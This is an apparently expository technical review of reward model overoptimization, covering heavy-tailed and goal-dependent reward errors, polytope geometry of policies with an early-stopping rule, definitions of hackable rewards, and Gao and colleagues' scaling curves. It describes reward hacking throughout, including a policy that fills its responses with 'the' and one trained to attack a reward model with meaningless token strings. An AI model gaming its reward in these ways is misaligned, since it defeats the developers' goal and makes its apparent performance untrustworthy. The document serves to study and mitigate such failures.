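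More selection gives much better results when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Ideal KL-penalized training multiplies each response's base probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the learned reward. If r is the true reward G plus an error X, then exp(r/β) = exp(G/β) · exp(X/β). When G and X are independent under the base policy, the error term doesn't affect the distribution of G, so the true reward is distributed exactly as if training had used it directly with the same β. The error increases the KL divergence from the base policy but does no other harm. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the average true reward can grow without limit as β shrinks, provided that the true reward has no upper bound.

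The split works only if exp(X/β) has a finite average. That average is always finite when the error is normally distributed, but it is infinite when the error is heavy-tailed, however strong the penalty.

Catastrophic Goodhart establishes which policies exist, but not which one a training run will find. Kwa and colleagues think KL and learned reward would more likely both keep growing, which might allow true reward to improve. They are more pessimistic about runs that hold KL at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its learned reward by making its rare exploits more extreme instead of more frequent.

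A further experiment produced the effect deliberately. It treated one reward model as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often a response contained the word "the". Midway through PPO training, the policy still wrote reasonable text, with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the learned reward passed one billion, even though the training software was adjusting the penalty towards a KL target of 0.5. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this, but when the true reward is heavy-tailed, clipping also removes information that matters. For example, a trading program trained on clipped profits has no incentive to increase its largest gains or reduce its largest losses.

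Whether a reward has a heavy tail depends on its scale as well as its ranking of responses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, raised a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth and tenth powers, keeping their signs. This leaves every ranking unchanged but makes extreme scores far more extreme. They used a stronger reward model's score as a stand-in for the true reward. In training with a KL penalty, that score rose and then collapsed while the learned reward kept climbing. With divergences that are closely related to chi-squared and penalize large probability ratios more steeply than KL, it mostly plateaued instead.

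All of these versions have the same ranking accuracy, so no accuracy benchmark could distinguish them. Best-of-n would also choose the same response under each, because it uses only the order of the scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that under best-of-n the average learned reward grows no faster than a power of log n, even for some heavy tails. That rules out a very large increase in learned reward at small KL, but it does not guarantee that true reward improves. In Kwa and colleagues' simulations, best-of-n lowered true reward.

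### The tails of actual reward models

To find out which of these cases describes real reward models, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences generated by a Llama chat model.

The Pythia scores for random text and the Starling scores for generated text looked approximately normal. The Starling scores for random text were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the generated text because nobody starts training from a policy that outputs random tokens.

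They also searched for high-scoring token sequences directly, using a method developed for finding adversarial prompts. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. A heavy tail would instead let a policy raise its average reward with almost no added KL.

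Newer reward models give similar results. Li, Qian and Mou (*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, 2026) sampled 5,000 completions from each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. The upper tail of each score distribution closely followed a normal curve, though the bulk was irregular. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to make the tails heavy artificially.

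This evidence makes catastrophic Goodhart an unlikely description of ordinary training today. It is weaker evidence about errors in general, for several reasons.

The tests measure the tail of the learned reward, G + X, not the tail of the error, X. A light-tailed sum usually means a light-tailed error, but the tests could miss a heavy-tailed error if very large values of X coincided with very negative values of G. Kwa and colleagues consider this possible but unusual. It would be especially bad because the true reward would be terrible where the learned reward looked unremarkable.

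Samples also provide little information about events much rarer than one in the sample size. The top 5% of 16,000 sequences contains 800 scores, enough for a standard fit to estimate the *tail index* with a standard error of about 0.035. This index is zero for an exponential-type tail and positive for a power law. But the estimate describes the tail only within the range of the sampled scores. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences, and strong optimization could find some that random sampling never would.

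Even within the data, estimates of tail shape can mislead. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied the scores that a toxicity classifier gave to language model outputs. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the tail index from 0.69 to 0.97, and a standard goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The tails also looked heavy only because the classifier outputs probabilities, which pile up just below 1. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the estimated indices at a higher threshold were all close to zero or slightly negative.

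These mistakes made the tails look heavier than they were, so they do not suggest that Kwa and colleagues missed a heavy tail. But Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a full tail distribution or check whether the estimate was stable across thresholds.

Pooling can also hide differences between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found a wide range of shapes. Their scores have a fixed maximum, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to it. They found that best-of-n works better with light tails than with heavy ones, but heaviness in this sense is a different property from the one in Kwa and colleagues' theorems.

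Finally, the tail can change during training, so a light tail under the base policy does not guarantee a light tail under the optimized policy. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model with token strings that did not have to be meaningful. Under a KL penalty, the reward distribution developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The target reward kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

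### Errors that depend on the goal

Most of the reassuring results assume that the error is independent of the true reward. But if a reward model overrates flattery, its errors will be largest on flattering answers, which may also be worse than average.

When goal and error are jointly normal, dependence changes surprisingly little. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if their covariance is c, the average goal at high scores is approximately

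m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Suppose that the goal has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25.

| Covariance of goal and error | Overall correlation of goal and measure | Share of apparent gain delivered |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.87 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.89 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 71% |

A positive covariance improves the correlation but makes the measure overstate the goal more, because good cases also tend to get positive errors. For a given share of cases kept, the average goal is still highest in the last row. If the goal and the errors are jointly normal, a measure that starts out useful stays useful as selection increases. The share delivered is negative only if a + c is negative, and then the measure would correlate negatively with the goal from the start, which any reasonable validation test would detect.

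Under other forms of dependence, more selection can stop raising the true reward even when the errors have light tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with a large variance when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The measure is unbiased at every level of true reward, but the highest scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle range. Under strong selection, the average true reward therefore cannot end up above 1, whereas with independent light-tailed error it would grow without limit.

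With heavy tails, dependence can turn a useless measure into a destructive one. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal is exponential with mean 1 and the error exceeds x with probability

exp(−g((x/η)^(b−1) − 1))

for a case with goal g, where η is the smallest possible error and b sets how quickly the tail thins. Large errors are therefore most common among the worst cases. Across all cases the error follows a power law, and among cases with an error above x the average goal is (η/x)^(b−1). This tends to zero, the worst possible value, whereas with independent error it would have returned to the average. A thinner tail also makes the fall faster. At x = 10η, the average goal is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5.

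Validation would probably not reveal this. With η = 0.1 and b = 5, the correlation between measure and goal is above 0.998. Errors outnumber good cases only above a score of about 21, and roughly one case in a billion scores that high.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that more selection can make the average goal value of the selected cases fall without limit. In their example, the goal value g is at most zero and has no lower bound. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of g, but follows a power law with exponent 4 + 1/(1 − g). The exponent is 5 for the best cases and approaches 4 for the worst, so errors have slightly heavier tails in the worst cases. Checking the measure's bias and variance separately for good, mediocre and terrible cases would not reveal the problem.

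This kind of dependence can come from a simple modeling mistake. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation program whose users gradually come to like what it shows them. The measure underestimated this effect but was otherwise right. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The highest goal score of any version was 56,539.

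In experiments with gold reward models, true reward falls even though reward models look light-tailed and independent light-tailed error should not make it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the error depends on true reward: the responses with the largest errors probably have features that people dislike, so optimizing for error lowers true reward. They also allow for simpler explanations. The reward models in those experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors, or better search methods might find heavy tails in open models too. An agent's environment can also create dependence, for example when every step the agent uses to exploit an error is one it cannot use to pursue the goal.

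## Why can true reward rise and then fall in a Markov decision process?

Competition for an agent's limited steps can make true reward rise and then fall even when the learned reward has no random noise or heavy tail. Karwowski and colleagues explain the effect geometrically, treating each policy as a point in space and optimization as a path through it.

### Policies as points in a polytope

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a policy can be represented by its occupancy measure, which has one coordinate for each state-action pair. The return is linear in these coordinates, so a step of a given length and direction changes the return by the same amount wherever it starts.

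Not every list of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The entries cannot be negative, and the visits to each state s′ have to match the arrivals there:

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) · P(start in s′) + γ · Σ μ(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a)

These conditions are all linear, so the feasible points form a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces such as a polygon in two dimensions or a cube in three. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. With |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope has |S| · (|A| − 1) dimensions, because each state adds one balance condition. On each face at least one entry is zero, usually because the policy never takes some action in some state.

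The best policy for a reward is at the point of the polytope that lies farthest in that reward's direction. Karwowski and colleagues measure how far apart two rewards' directions are by the *projected angle*. They first project each reward onto the directions in which occupancy can change. This removes the part that cannot affect any choice between policies, which they identify as potential shaping, a bonus that the agent later gives back. They then take the angle between the projected rewards. At 0° the rewards order all policies identically, and at 180° they order them in reverse. At 90°, a step straight along the learned reward leaves the true return unchanged.

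With a single state, the projection only subtracts each reward's mean, so the cosine of the angle is the ordinary correlation between the rewards, with every action weighted equally. A small angle makes a loss less likely but does not rule it out. For the five responses in the first table of this report, learned reward P is about 21° from the true reward and Q is about 40°, yet fully optimizing Q finds the best response and fully optimizing P does not.

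### A path that turns at a face

Suppose two coordinates, x and y, can vary within a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is a two-dimensional slice of a polytope, treated here as the whole polytope. The true reward is (1, 0), so the true return is x. The learned reward is (0.6, 0.8), so the learned return is 0.6x + 0.8y. Both rewards have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so the angle between them is about 53°.

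The sloping side of the triangle imposes the constraint x + y/2 ≤ 1. A unit of y uses half as much of this limit as a unit of x, and it adds more to the learned return.

*Steepest ascent* always moves in the permitted direction that raises the learned return fastest. From (0, 0) it moves in the direction of the learned reward, so x and y both increase until the path meets the sloping side at (0.6, 0.8), where the budget runs out. After that, the learned return can rise only if x decreases and y increases, so the path follows the side to (0, 2).

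| Point on the path | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8), where the path turns | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0, 2), the end | 1.6 | 0 |

Away from the faces, the true return is guaranteed to rise if the angle between the true and learned rewards is below 90°. Once the path meets a face, it follows the learned reward's projection onto that face, and the true return is no longer guaranteed to rise. It can fall there only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the learned reward and the perpendicular to the face. In the triangle, the learned reward is 26.6° from the perpendicular to the sloping side, so the true return can fall along that side only if the two rewards are more than 26.6° apart.

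A large angle does not guarantee a decline, however. The reward (−0.28, 0.96) is also 53° from the learned reward, on the opposite side. If this were the true reward, the true return would again be 0.6 at the turn, but it would then climb to 1.92 at (0, 2), the highest value in the triangle. The true return is the same in both cases up to the turn, so a developer who measured it at every point along the way could not tell whether the next stretch would more than triple the return or eliminate it.

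True return is more likely to fall later in the path because the gain in learned return per unit of distance never increases. If a later stretch were steeper than the one before it, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would also be steeper than the earlier stretch. Steepest ascent would have taken that line, which is available because the polytope is convex. As the gain shrinks, the angle between the path and the learned reward's direction grows, and each step lowers return under more of the rewards that could be the true one.

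The true return can also change direction more than once, because a path through a polytope can turn at every new face. For example, we can add a third coordinate z to the triangle, ranging from 0 to 4, with each unit of z adding 0.5 to the learned return and 0.2 to the true return. The true return first rises to 0.7, falls to 0.4 while x decreases and y increases, and then rises to 0.8 when only z can still increase. Someone who watched the middle of this run would conclude that further optimization was harmful, although the final policy is better than the first peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true reward changes direction at most once for some methods that apply a learned reward when a model answers, instead of during training.

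### When to stop

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive a stopping rule for a developer who doesn't know the true reward but can put an upper limit θ on its angle from the learned reward.

Consider a step at an angle α to the learned reward. The least favourable true reward within the limit lies on the far side of the learned reward, at an angle of α + θ from the step. Its return falls when α + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same condition as cos α < sin θ. The developer can compute cos α without the true reward, because it is the learned return gained per unit of distance, divided by the length of the projected learned reward. So a move from policy A to policy B lowers the return of at least one possible true reward exactly when

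(J₁(B) − J₁(A)) / ‖μ_B − μ_A‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖

where J₁ is the learned return and ‖R₁‖ the length of the projected learned reward. The rule is to stop before the first step that meets this condition. Since the rate of gain never increases along the path, no other stopping point on it has a better worst case. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, so anyone implementing the rule should use the condition above.)

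In the triangle, the learned return grows at a rate of 1 on the first stretch and 0.447 along the sloping side. The sine of 53° is 0.8, which is between these two rates, so the rule allows the first stretch and stops at (0.6, 0.8), where the true return peaks along the path. The developer still has a regret of 0.4, because the policy at (1, 0) has a true return of 1 and is not on the path.

Suppose the developer wrongly believes that the angle is at most 20°. The threshold drops to 0.342, the rate of 0.447 exceeds it, and optimization continues to (0, 2), where the true return is zero. Any limit below 26.6° has the same result here, while with any limit from there up to 90°, optimization stops at the peak. A developer who assumed 30° would therefore lose no true return, despite being badly wrong about the reward. Karwowski and colleagues warn that when the true angle exceeds the assumed limit,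 the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule. A limit set too high keeps the guarantee but may stop the run too soon.

They also derive a method that searches all policies, not just those on one path. It maximizes the learned return minus a penalty proportional to the occupancy vector's perpendicular distance from the line along the learned reward. For a learned reward of length 1, the penalty is tan θ per unit of distance. Suppose the limit θ is 53°. The point (0.6, 0.8) is on the line, so it has no penalty and scores 1. The point (0, 2) is 1.2 away from the line and scores 1.6 − 1.6 = 0. The method therefore chooses the same policy as the stopping rule, and with θ at 20° it makes the same mistake.

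### Why the angle is hard to know

The projected angle gives equal weight to every combination of state and action, but validation data mostly cover what people or the base policy actually do, so ordinary validation does not measure the angle. For example, suppose a system chooses among five responses. Four are equally common, and their learned and true rewards are both 0, 1, 2 and 3. The fifth, which the base policy gives once in a million times, has a learned reward of 10 and a true reward of −10. Under the base policy, the correlation between the two rewards is above 0.999, but the projected angle between them is about 151°.

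Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or directly from expensive evaluations such as expert judgement. The five-response example shows that those evaluations would have to include choices that almost nobody makes.

A reader raised a related objection in a comment on Karwowski and colleagues' post summarizing their paper. The reader argued that if a learned utility is within ε of the true one everywhere, optimizing it loses at most 2ε of true utility, so a good approximation is already safe. In familiar cases of Goodhart's law, such as a nail factory that meets its quota with tiny, useless nails, the measure stops being even roughly right outside the range where people had used it. The reader concluded that Goodhart's law is about generalization, and that limiting the angle assumes that problem away.

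This is a fair criticism of the stopping rule as a practical safeguard, but it doesn't undermine the explanation of the decline. In the triangle, nothing changes outside the familiar range because both rewards are linear everywhere. The path turns only because the budget runs out. The example also satisfies the 2ε bound, since the two returns differ by 1.6 at (0, 2) and the resulting regret is 1.

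The limit on the angle, θ, could also shrink during training. Karwowski and colleagues describe, but did not test, a procedure in which the developer optimizes until the stopping rule is met, gets better information about the true reward, and continues with an improved learned reward and a smaller θ. Each stop marks the point where the remaining uncertainty begins to matter. They prove that the procedure ends at the best policy under the true reward if the information eventually becomes exact.

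The rule is also hard to compute. The number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states, so exact steepest ascent is feasible only in very small problems. Karwowski and colleagues approximated it with the two temperature methods described earlier, an entropy bonus and a softened choice of actions. In larger problems, a developer could estimate occupancies by running the policy many times, though this would take time and the estimates would be somewhat noisy.

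### How often random rewards produce a decline

To see how common these declines are, Karwowski and colleagues built several families of small environments:

- square grids with 2 to 14 cells on each side
- grids with a cliff along the bottom row, where an agent next to the edge could slip off
- branching trees of depth 2 to 9
- environments with 2 to 512 states and random transitions.

In each environment, they drew two reward functions at random from the same distribution and set a random share of the values to zero. They used one as the true reward and mixed it with the other in different proportions to make ten learned rewards, ranging from close to the true reward to nearly unrelated to it. They then optimized each learned reward at 27 levels of pressure and recorded the true return, rescaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1.

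The true return ended below its highest value in 19.3% of 30,400 combinations of environment, learned reward and training method. In most of the others, more optimization helped or did no harm. The 19.3% includes drops of any size, and small drops were much more common than large ones.

Separate experiments on the random-transition environments support the geometric account. Larger angles went with larger drops and earlier peaks, though the angle explained only about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop. Drops were slightly larger when the agent gave more weight to distant rewards. The number of states had no clear effect, so these results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger environments.

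The 19.3% figure depends on how the experimenters generated their reward pairs, so it is not a base rate for learned rewards. Two random vectors with many entries are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the mixing proportions determined how many learned rewards were close to the true one. Different proportions would have given a different percentage. Another comment on the summary post calls the random choice of rewards "an extremely dubious assumption".

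The errors in the experiment were also independent across states, whereas a reward fitted to human data tends to be accurate where data are plentiful and wrong in a consistent direction elsewhere, for example on every padded answer. Such errors could make declines more or less common than 19.3%, depending on whether the optimized policy visits the states where they occur. Still, declines occurred regularly in the experiment's ordinary environments with arbitrary rewards, so they don't require a specially constructed case.

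The same commenter doubts that the geometry describes language models, since reinforcement learning on them probably differs greatly from steepest ascent through occupancy measures. Because all responses share the same weights, a training step can't simply move in whichever direction raises learned return fastest. The polytope still limits what any policy can achieve, and perfect optimization would end at a point that maximizes learned return. But we can't predict from the geometry whether or when true return will peak before that point in an actual training run.

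### What caution costs

Karwowski and colleagues applied the stopping rule to the same environments. It prevented every decline but also gave up a lot of true reward. The table shows the losses for policies trained with an entropy bonus. The other training method gave almost the same results.

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median true reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
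| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids with rewards at the exits | 29% | 21% |
| Grids with a safe path | 41% | 36% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

The losses occur because the rule is pessimistic. It stops as soon as the next step would lower the return under at least one reward within the limit, even though the step would raise it under most of the others. If the true reward in the triangle were (−0.28, 0.96), the rule would still stop at (0.6, 0.8) and forgo more than two-thirds of the available return. The rule cannot distinguish this case from the one in which stopping preserves all the return.

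Even in the runs where the true return would have fallen, stopping early often gave less true reward than optimizing all the way. On a line fitted to those runs, the two did equally well when the drop was about 0.2, a fifth of the distance between the worst policy and the best. For smaller drops, optimizing all the way gave more true reward on average, though individual runs varied widely around the line. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the early-stopping rule when avoiding a decline matters more than good average performance. Losses were smaller when the learned reward was close to the true one.

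### Rewards that no optimizer could misuse

The stopping rule depends on the path that optimization takes, but a stronger guarantee would cover every path. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards *hackable* if the rewards rank some two policies in strictly opposite orders. If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*, and increasing the learned return can never lower the true return. One reward in an unhackable pair may still give equal returns to policies that have different returns under the other.

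Their example is a robot that cleans a house. Suppose the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the learned reward is 1 for each room. The learned reward is safe as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. Any two rooms are truly worth at least 2.5, more than any single room. If the kitchen were worth 3, the two rewards would be hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom would have a higher learned return than cleaning the kitchen alone, but a lower true return.

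Even the safe version fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic every day has a learned return and a true return of 1. Cleaning the kitchen on nine days out of ten has a lower learned return (0.9) but a higher true return (1.8).

Skalse and colleagues consider sets of policies that contain an *open* subset, meaning that some policy can change slightly in every possible direction without leaving the set. They prove that on any such set, a pair of rewards is unhackable (no change of policy raises one while lowering the other) only if the two order all policies identically or one of them is constant.

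Each reward has contours in the polytope, flat surfaces on which its return stays the same. If the angle between two rewards is neither 0° nor 180°, their contours cross and form a wedge of directions in which one return rises while the other falls. From the point (0.3, 0.3) in the triangle, moving left by 0.1 and up by 0.1 raises the learned return by 0.02 and lowers the true return by 0.1. The wedge exists at every interior point, however small the angle. At 180°, every step that raises one return lowers the other.

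The theorem still applies when we consider only policies whose learned return is within some fixed distance of the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because each set contains an open subset. A learned reward that passes every test on near-optimal policies is therefore still hackable unless it orders all of those policies correctly.

Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for these, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, as with the robot that cannot act at random. The proof gradually rotates one reward away from the other until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original theorem also needs the policies' occupancy measures not to all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, any reward favours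 one, favours the other or ties them, and a tie makes it constant, so no partner can agree only partly. The added condition excludes only degenerate cases like this one.

The exception has little practical use. It establishes that certain rewards exist, but gives no reason to expect that a reward fitted to human choices will be one of them. Trained policies also usually retain some randomness.

### Is the standard too strict?

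Almost every pair of rewards in the random-environment experiment was hackable, yet the true return declined in only 19.3% of cases. In the triangle, for example, the learned reward and (−0.28, 0.96) are a hackable pair. But if (−0.28, 0.96) is the true reward, steepest ascent improves the true return at every step and ends at the best policy, because its path does not pass through the policies on which the two rewards disagree.

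Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their main concern is that the definition treats both kinds of disagreement alike. Behaviour with a low learned return and a high true return usually does no harm, because optimization is unlikely to find it. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change along the way. They make an exception for simple behaviour of this kind, which might appear early in training and lead people to trust the learned reward more than they should. Further optimization would then replace that behaviour with something worse.

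They suggest counting only disagreements larger than some tolerance, or weighting each disagreement by how likely optimization is to encounter it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops the first idea for cases where the reward is right but the planner's model of the environment is wrong. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and both margins exceed ε. The paper proves that this cannot happen below a certain planning horizon. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.1, and the models' transition probabilities differ by at most 0.001 in total variation, a standard measure of distance between distributions. The safe horizon is then about 10.6 steps. If the transition probabilities differ by up to 0.01 instead, the safe horizon falls to 3.7 steps.

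The central step of that proof also applies to rewards. If the learned and true returns differ by at most ε for every policy, they can still rank two policies in opposite orders, but the two margins then add up to at most 2ε, so the margins can't both exceed ε. Like the 2ε bound on regret, this result requires accuracy across all policies, including those that no validation test has tried.

Another response is to change the point of comparison. Laidlaw and colleagues count a proxy as hacked only if optimizing it leaves true reward below the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object more generally to theory that compares policies with the best possible one, since a policy can fall short of the best and still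 be beneficial. They propose calling performance detrimental only when it is worse than what would have happened without an agent.

If the corner (0, 0) stands for having no agent, no policy in the original triangle is detrimental. Fully optimizing the learned reward loses all the true return gained on the first stretch, but only brings it back to zero, where it started. The same endpoint becomes harmful if the true reward is changed slightly to (0.98, −0.2), about 65° from the learned reward. The true return then rises to 0.43 at the turn and falls to −0.4. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues classifies both pairs of true and learned rewards as hackable and does not distinguish the useless outcome from the harmful one.

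Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are better suited to training a policy in a controlled setting than to being optimized without limit as a specification. They recommend that developers validate the resulting policy before deploying it. Developers then test the behaviour that the reward produced instead of the reward itself, and so they test the part of the polytope that optimization reached.

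## What do measured curves for language reward models show?

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model to score optimized policies at many levels of optimization pressure. Human scoring would have required far too many ratings. Many later measurements copy their 2022 design.

### The 2022 experiment

The models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and the prompts covered a broad range of language tasks. In most runs the base policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had learned to imitate answers written by people. It generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the 6-billion-parameter gold model scored both. The higher-scoring response always counted as the preferred one, so the labels contained no random mistakes. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and used the rest to check them. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.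 Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller ones but dropped them because they barely beat chance.

They then optimized against the proxies with best-of-n sampling and PPO. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. They shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. As optimization pressure grew, the gold score typically rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

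The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions, and results for individual questions are much less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy score among 10, using a proxy of 12 million parameters, was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top response among 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a far higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top response described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, slightly above that of the right answer.

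### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against d = √KL. A simple case explains the square root. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ under the base policy, and optimization shifts the whole distribution up by m. The KL divergence is then m²/(2σ²), so m = √2 · σ · d, and the gain is proportional to d. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, in a model with normal rewards, no policy with the same KL can gain more.

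The measured gains start to rise in roughly this way and then bend over. Two formulas describe them, where R is the gain in gold score over the base policy:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which often has the same letter.)

For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). One caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and therefore four times its KL.

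For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β − β log d. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), where the distance is e times its value at the peak and the KL is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

Dividing d by the peak's distance and R by the peak's height removes both constants. The formulas become x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning, where x is the rescaled distance. All curves that fit the same formula therefore have the same shape.

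| KL, as a multiple of the peak's KL | Gain under best-of-n, relative to the peak | Gain under reinforcement learning, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

If the formulas hold, stopping at a quarter of the KL at which true reward peaks would lose at most a quarter of the peak gain. Under best-of-n, continuing to four times that KL would erase the entire gain.

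However, the return to zero is mostly an extrapolation. Suppose best-of-n peaks at n = 1,000, which is 5.9 nats. The formula then puts the return to zero at four times that distance, 23.6 nats, which would take about 50 billion samples per prompt to reach. Within the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues tested, the formula predicts a return to zero only if the peak comes by about n = 32.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested the best-of-n formula on data that played no part in choosing it. The researchers chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. This is better evidence than most fitted curves have, though the sixtyfold increase in n only raises d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the early part of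 each curve and compared its predictions with the later part. This test is weaker because they had chosen the formula after seeing complete curves.

The reinforcement learning formula also fails near zero. As d approaches zero, −β log d grows without limit, so the formula implies an infinite rate of improvement at the start of training. In the normal case above, the rate can't exceed √2 · σ. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope at zero finite, but the new formula extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried d(α − βd^γ), which needs a third constant. The best fits had a small γ, which makes the curve nearly the same as the logarithmic one. The formula they kept describes the range they measured, but no theory of reward models predicts it.

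### What moves the peak

*Reward-model size* has the clearest effect. With the policy and the data held fixed, the coefficients change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α barely changes, so nearly all the improvement comes from a smaller β. Small changes in β can have a large effect because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises it by 32%. In the best-of-n formula, the same cut with a fixed α would multiply the peak's KL by only 1.6 and its height by 1.25.

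More comparisons also raise the gold score and reduce the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and extra passes over the same data didn't help. Averaged across proxy sizes, validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The coefficients showed no clear trend as the amount of data increased. Aouad and colleagues later addressed this with a formula for the height of the peak.

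Gao and colleagues also guessed that two proxies with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of the mix of size and data behind that loss. If they were right, an ordinary held-out test would be very informative. They found weak support for this guess at n = 1,000. Wen and colleagues found evidence against it in experiments where reward models of similar accuracy led to different regret, although accuracy and loss are different measures.

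*Policy size* mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

The KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond stopping training sooner. At a given KL, runs with different penalties reached the same gold score, but the penalty increased the proxy score and so widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings for PPO.

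Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) provide a partial check in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which reproduced the rise and fall with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and their gold model 7 billion, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With flipped labels and a single reward model, a penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated the decline, but the final gold score was significantly worse than with weaker penalties. Early stopping could explain this if such a strong penalty halted the policy well before its peak.

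### Does the curve reveal which Goodhart effect caused it?

Gao and colleagues link α and β to different kinds of failure. Under independent normal noise, the gold score gains a fixed fraction of the proxy's gain. The proxy score is roughly linear in d, so they use how far α falls below the proxy's slope as a measure of regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains declines in true reward in the same way.

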